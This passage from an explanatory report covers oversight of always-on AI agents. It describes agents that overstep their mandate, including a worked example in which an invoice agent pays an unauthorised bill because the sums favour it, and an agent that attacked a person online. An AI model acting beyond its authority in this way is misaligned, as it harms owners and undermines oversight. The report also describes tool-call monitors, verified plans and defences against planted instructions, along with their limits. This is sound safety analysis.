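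The agent also records each comparison, so when it does nothing overnight, its owner can tell whether it decided to wait or whether nothing cleared the bar. Goal-driven autonomy already let agents form goals from unexpected observations, and the gate adds a separate test of whether to pursue them now. However, the paper leaves the formulas for readiness, the bar and the value of each behaviour to whoever builds the agent. It also reports no experiments, so nobody knows yet how often such a gate would let an agent act at the right time.

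### Weighing benefit against interruption

A simpler rule, which covers part of the same decision, is that an agent should intervene only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm of interrupting. Tao An organises the research around this rule in *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of assistants such as smart glasses. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) traces the idea to work by Eric Horvitz in 1999. According to An, researchers studied the harm of interruptions rigorously between 1999 and 2017, when no assistant could do much, and builders of today's capable agents have rediscovered only fragments of that work.

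Suppose the invoice agent spots a £60 charge that has a 30% chance of being a duplicate. Telling the owner has an expected benefit of 0.3 × £60 = £18. The agent should therefore tell the owner during office hours if the interruption costs £5 worth of their time, but not at 3 a.m. if waking them costs £50.

The benefit should be what the agent gains by speaking now instead of later. If the owner can dispute the charge just as easily at 9 a.m., waking them gains nothing, however large the charge. But if £2,000 will leave the account at 6 a.m. and can't be recovered, the same 30% chance is worth £600, and the agent should wake the owner. A message in a group chat is more disruptive because it interrupts everybody.

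*PRISM* (2026) describes a gate of this kind that weighs the harm of a false alarm against the harm of failing to help, and uses slower reasoning that takes more computation only in some cases. On a benchmark of proactive assistance, it cut false alarms by about 23% compared with strong alternatives, and raised F1, a combined measure of missed opportunities and false alarms, by about 20%. The gate is separate from the model that writes the response, so its builders can adjust and audit it on its own.

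An thinks the main obstacle is measurement. Designers of health apps can randomly vary when they send a prompt and check the effect on an outcome that researchers have already validated. General assistants have no such agreed outcome, so they have no reliable score from which to learn good timing. An proposes a benchmark and checked its scoring on 131.5 hours of labelled data. The scores could separate a few reference policies, but the check did not show that they match what users want.

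### Why a benefit isn't permission

How disruptive an interruption would be has no bearing on whether the agent is allowed to take the action it plans. Worse, the rule makes acting seem less disruptive than asking, because an agent that acts silently interrupts nobody.

Suppose the printer emails at 3 a.m. with an offer of £180 off the £1,800 bill if the firm pays by eight. The owner has authorised the agent to pay only bills that are already due, and this one isn't. If there is an even chance that the owner would accept the offer, the choices look like this:

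| Choice | Expected benefit | Cost of interrupting | Net | Within the mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now | £180 | £0 | £180 | No |
| Wake the owner and ask | £90 | £50 | £40 | Yes |
| Leave a note for nine | £0 | £0 | £0 | Yes |

By the sum alone, the agent should pay. If it first removes whatever it has no authority to do, it should wake the owner. (An offer that expires before anyone is awake is also a common sort of fraud, which is another reason to ask.)

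In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang and colleagues treat authorisation as a constraint on the decision. This is better than adding a penalty for exceeding authority, which a large enough discount would outweigh. Their agent can remain silent, ask, assist or act, and they count misunderstanding, overreach and loss of privacy as harms, along with interruption. Dias Ferreira also applies the limits before comparing values, so the agent picks the best permitted behaviour.

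### Keeping stored permission up to date

A check on authority is only as good as the agent's record of what it may do. In their June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues supplement the six properties applied earlier to the owner's April note with five invariants, rules that should hold whenever an agent writes, changes, uses or deletes a stored item:

| Invariant | What it requires | How the invoice agent could break it |
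|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | Only current permission can support an action, and permission never silently widens again | It pays with bank access that the owner has withdrawn |
| Scope non-expansion | An item stays within the users and tasks it was meant for | It applies one supplier's payment terms to all of them |
| Deletion propagation | Deleting an item also removes copies and summaries of it | It follows a summary of a deleted note |
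| Provenance preservation | A summary keeps enough of its history for someone to check it | It saves new bank details without recording that they came from an email |
| Rollback traceability | Each action links back to the items that justified it | Nobody can find which payments relied on a false note |

An agent that forgets everything between tasks satisfies all five automatically, but they can conflict for an always-on agent. For example, a permanent log helps people trace an action but makes the logged data harder to delete.

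Some of the 435 works in the survey offer practical tools. One ties an agent's credentials to a signal that the delegating agent is still running, so they expire soon after the signal stops. Another examined 2,050 real memory entries and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking.

Of the 435 works, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Only 72 address authority, and 27 offer any way to roll back. None reports how often recovery succeeds after bad information gets in, or what resources it takes. Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on governance, so they probably didn't miss a large body of it by looking in the wrong places, but they call the counts estimates, not a census. A second person who labelled 236 of the works agreed with the original labels only moderately well, at 0.74 for the six properties.

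Rolling an agent back to an earlier saved state can be dangerous because the agent may repeat a request in slightly different words, which leads an outside service to treat it as new. An agent that rolls back to before a payment could therefore make the payment again.

Ding and colleagues also ran a small test in which seven systems received a series of events, such as a deletion request, a withdrawn permission or a planted instruction, and then answered neutral questions. Each system had 15 positive duties, such as reporting the current permission and recording a rollback. Three systems that stored the raw text of events each met 7 of the 15, despite searching that text in different ways. Two that extracted short facts from the events met only 3 and 4, apparently because extraction discarded details such as whether a permission was still valid. A system with no memory met none, but it passed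 all 41 checks for leaks because it stored nothing, so a test for leaks alone would have ranked it first.

The pilot shows that remembering an event and keeping track of permission are separate abilities, at least in these setups. It doesn't show that commercial memory products generally fail, since the main tests had nine fault patterns and used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. One system met all 15 duties, but it applied the test's own rules directly, so its score shows only that the duties are achievable. The obvious next experiment, which Ding and colleagues didn't try, is to add permission and deletion records to an ordinary memory store and see how much of the gap closes.

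### Checking every tool call

An agent may ignore its records even if they are perfect, so several groups have put a check between the model and its tools, much as Simplex puts one between a complex controller and the motors. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent tries to make a payment, a rule might check whether the amount is over £500 and, if so, ask the owner to confirm the payment.

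Many rules depend on what happened earlier. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a system called FORGE that records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. Before the action runs, FORGE checks it against rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. In their notation, a rule for the invoice agent might be:

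Deny(a) :- Payment(a), NewBankDetails(a), not OwnerConfirmed(a)

That is, the rule blocks action a if it is a payment to new bank details that the owner hasn't confirmed. Nothing the model writes can override the rule, because the check runs outside the model.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with three models on simulated customer service. It raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks. Average running time rose by less than 7% and the cost of using the models by less than 4%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which reports similar tests, suggests that blocking forbidden actions helps agents finish their work because such actions can change a record in a way that makes the task impossible to complete.

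Protecting against planted instructions reduced agents' usefulness much more. In another benchmark, an agent with a basic defence fell for 14.1% of attacks and completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. With FORGE's rules about where an action's details came from, attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time, but the agent completed only 62.5% of ordinary tasks. A stricter policy, which blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted material, cut the attack success rate to 0.6% and task completion to 33.2%. The invoice agent reads strangers' emails in nearly every run, so the stricter policy would stop it from doing almost anything consequential.

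The more permissive policy has a different problem, because it checks whether the user requested the effect of an action, and self-started work has no such request behind it. The owner would have to write the standing mandate as a set of requests that the checker can read, such as "pay bills from these suppliers when they fall due".

FORGE blocks a bad step but doesn't supply a better one. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a plan that software verifies before the agent calls any tool. A language model first drafts formal rules from a company's written policy, and people check them. For each task, the agent writes a plan with explicit branches. A program called Dafny tries to prove that every tool call meets its conditions, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the policy. For example, if an airline can't cancel a booking without first checking whether the passenger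 has already flown, Dafny rejects a plan that skips the check, and the agent can try again up to eight times. A monitor also checks each call as the plan runs. If it blocks one, the agent looks in the plan for another way forward.

This is close to what Shakey's planner and PLANEX did together, but adds rules about what the robot must not do. It can also enforce later duties, such as a rule in the tests that required the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor that only blocks bad calls can't ensure that this happens.

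Across 207 tasks and four models, SOTERIA had no rule violations, while no competing method avoided violations on more than 93% of the tasks in any benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. On long file-handling tasks, it completed only 18.6%, while the same model without any safeguard completed 30.2% but broke rules in more than half of those.

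The monitor helps explain the perfect record, because it blocks every call that would break a rule. When He and colleagues used verified plans without the monitor, one model still broke rules in 20% of airline tasks. They also corrected faulty rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. *NOMOS* (2026) warns that an enforcement layer with no judgement of its own applies a defective rule exactly as written. For example, the £500 approval rule would let a £499 payment through in every run.

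Writing the 24 to 41 rules for each benchmark took a few hours. With Opus 4.6, the safeguard raised the cost of an airline task from 32 cents to about 80 cents, because the agent made a new plan every time the customer spoke. It cut the cost of a file task, which involved a single request, from 97 cents to 43 because the plan prevented wasted steps. A run that starts at 3 a.m. is more like the file tasks, since no one is there to change the request halfway through.

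### What official texts require

None of the main official texts generally requires a person to be present at every decision.

| Text | Legal force | Does it assume a person at each decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Binding, but only for high-risk systems and not yet in application | No, except for most uses of remote biometric identification |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | No, only at important checkpoints |
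| US work on agent standards | None so far | No |

Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

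These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers then agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An agent that pays a small firm's bills probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 may never apply to it. An always-on agent that screens job applicants could be "in use" day and night, and the Act doesn't specify whether an overseer asleep with a phone nearby is enough.

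Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance, make specific people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and prepare its users. It also recommends that people approve actions at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible step. The framework warns that reviewers may come to trust the agent too readily, as the testers did when they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. This advice fits the invoice agent well, but the owner still has to decide what the agent should do if it reaches a checkpoint at 3 a.m., when no one may be available to approve the action.

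In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In a concept paper that month, the institute asked how organisations should identify agents, authorise them, log what they do and link them to people who can give approval. The paper sets no requirements, but these are the right questions for work that nobody requested, because a bank that receives a payment order from an agent at 3 a.m. needs some way to check who authorised it.

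These measures are easier to apply when one organisation controls every agent involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, distinguishes that setting from one where agents from several organisations share agreed rules, and from the open internet, where there is no central authority. In more open settings, the organisation that deploys an agent can apply fewer of the controls itself. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was on the open internet, and he had to ask its anonymous operator to shut it down. The Australian study makes no policy recommendations.

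### The dispute over full autonomy

In February 2025, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They argued mainly that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. As an example, they recalled that in 1980 US warning computers falsely indicated a Soviet missile attack, and people averted disaster by checking other sources, a check that a fully autonomous system might have had no one to make.

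Dias Ferreira's framework supports the view that people can keep control without approving each step if they set firm limits and can withdraw permission. It would keep permission boundaries, approval gates and the means to revoke permission outside the agent, where the agent can't bypass them, and require every agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down. It also treats agents that start their own work without a mandate as a governance risk.

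The two sides are closer than they appear, since an agent that can't get past its limits isn't fully autonomous in Mitchell's sense. They disagree mainly about whether the limits will hold. The results from FORGE and SOTERIA are encouraging for written rules, but neither system was tested against a highly capable model trying to get round it. Limits also need somebody to maintain them. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had an operator who could have stopped it at any time but left it running for six days.

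A ban would also miss many agents that can do harm. The invoice agent writes no code, so it falls below Mitchell's top level, yet it can still empty the firm's account. A mandate with a hard limit and an expiry date is more useful for an agent like this. If the bank itself caps the agent's payments at £1,000 a day and the permission lapses after seven days unless the owner renews it, the agent can lose at most £7,000 before somebody has to look at it again. Nobody can cap the damage from a mistaken missile launch in this way, so the case for requiring a person to be involved in that decision is much stronger.
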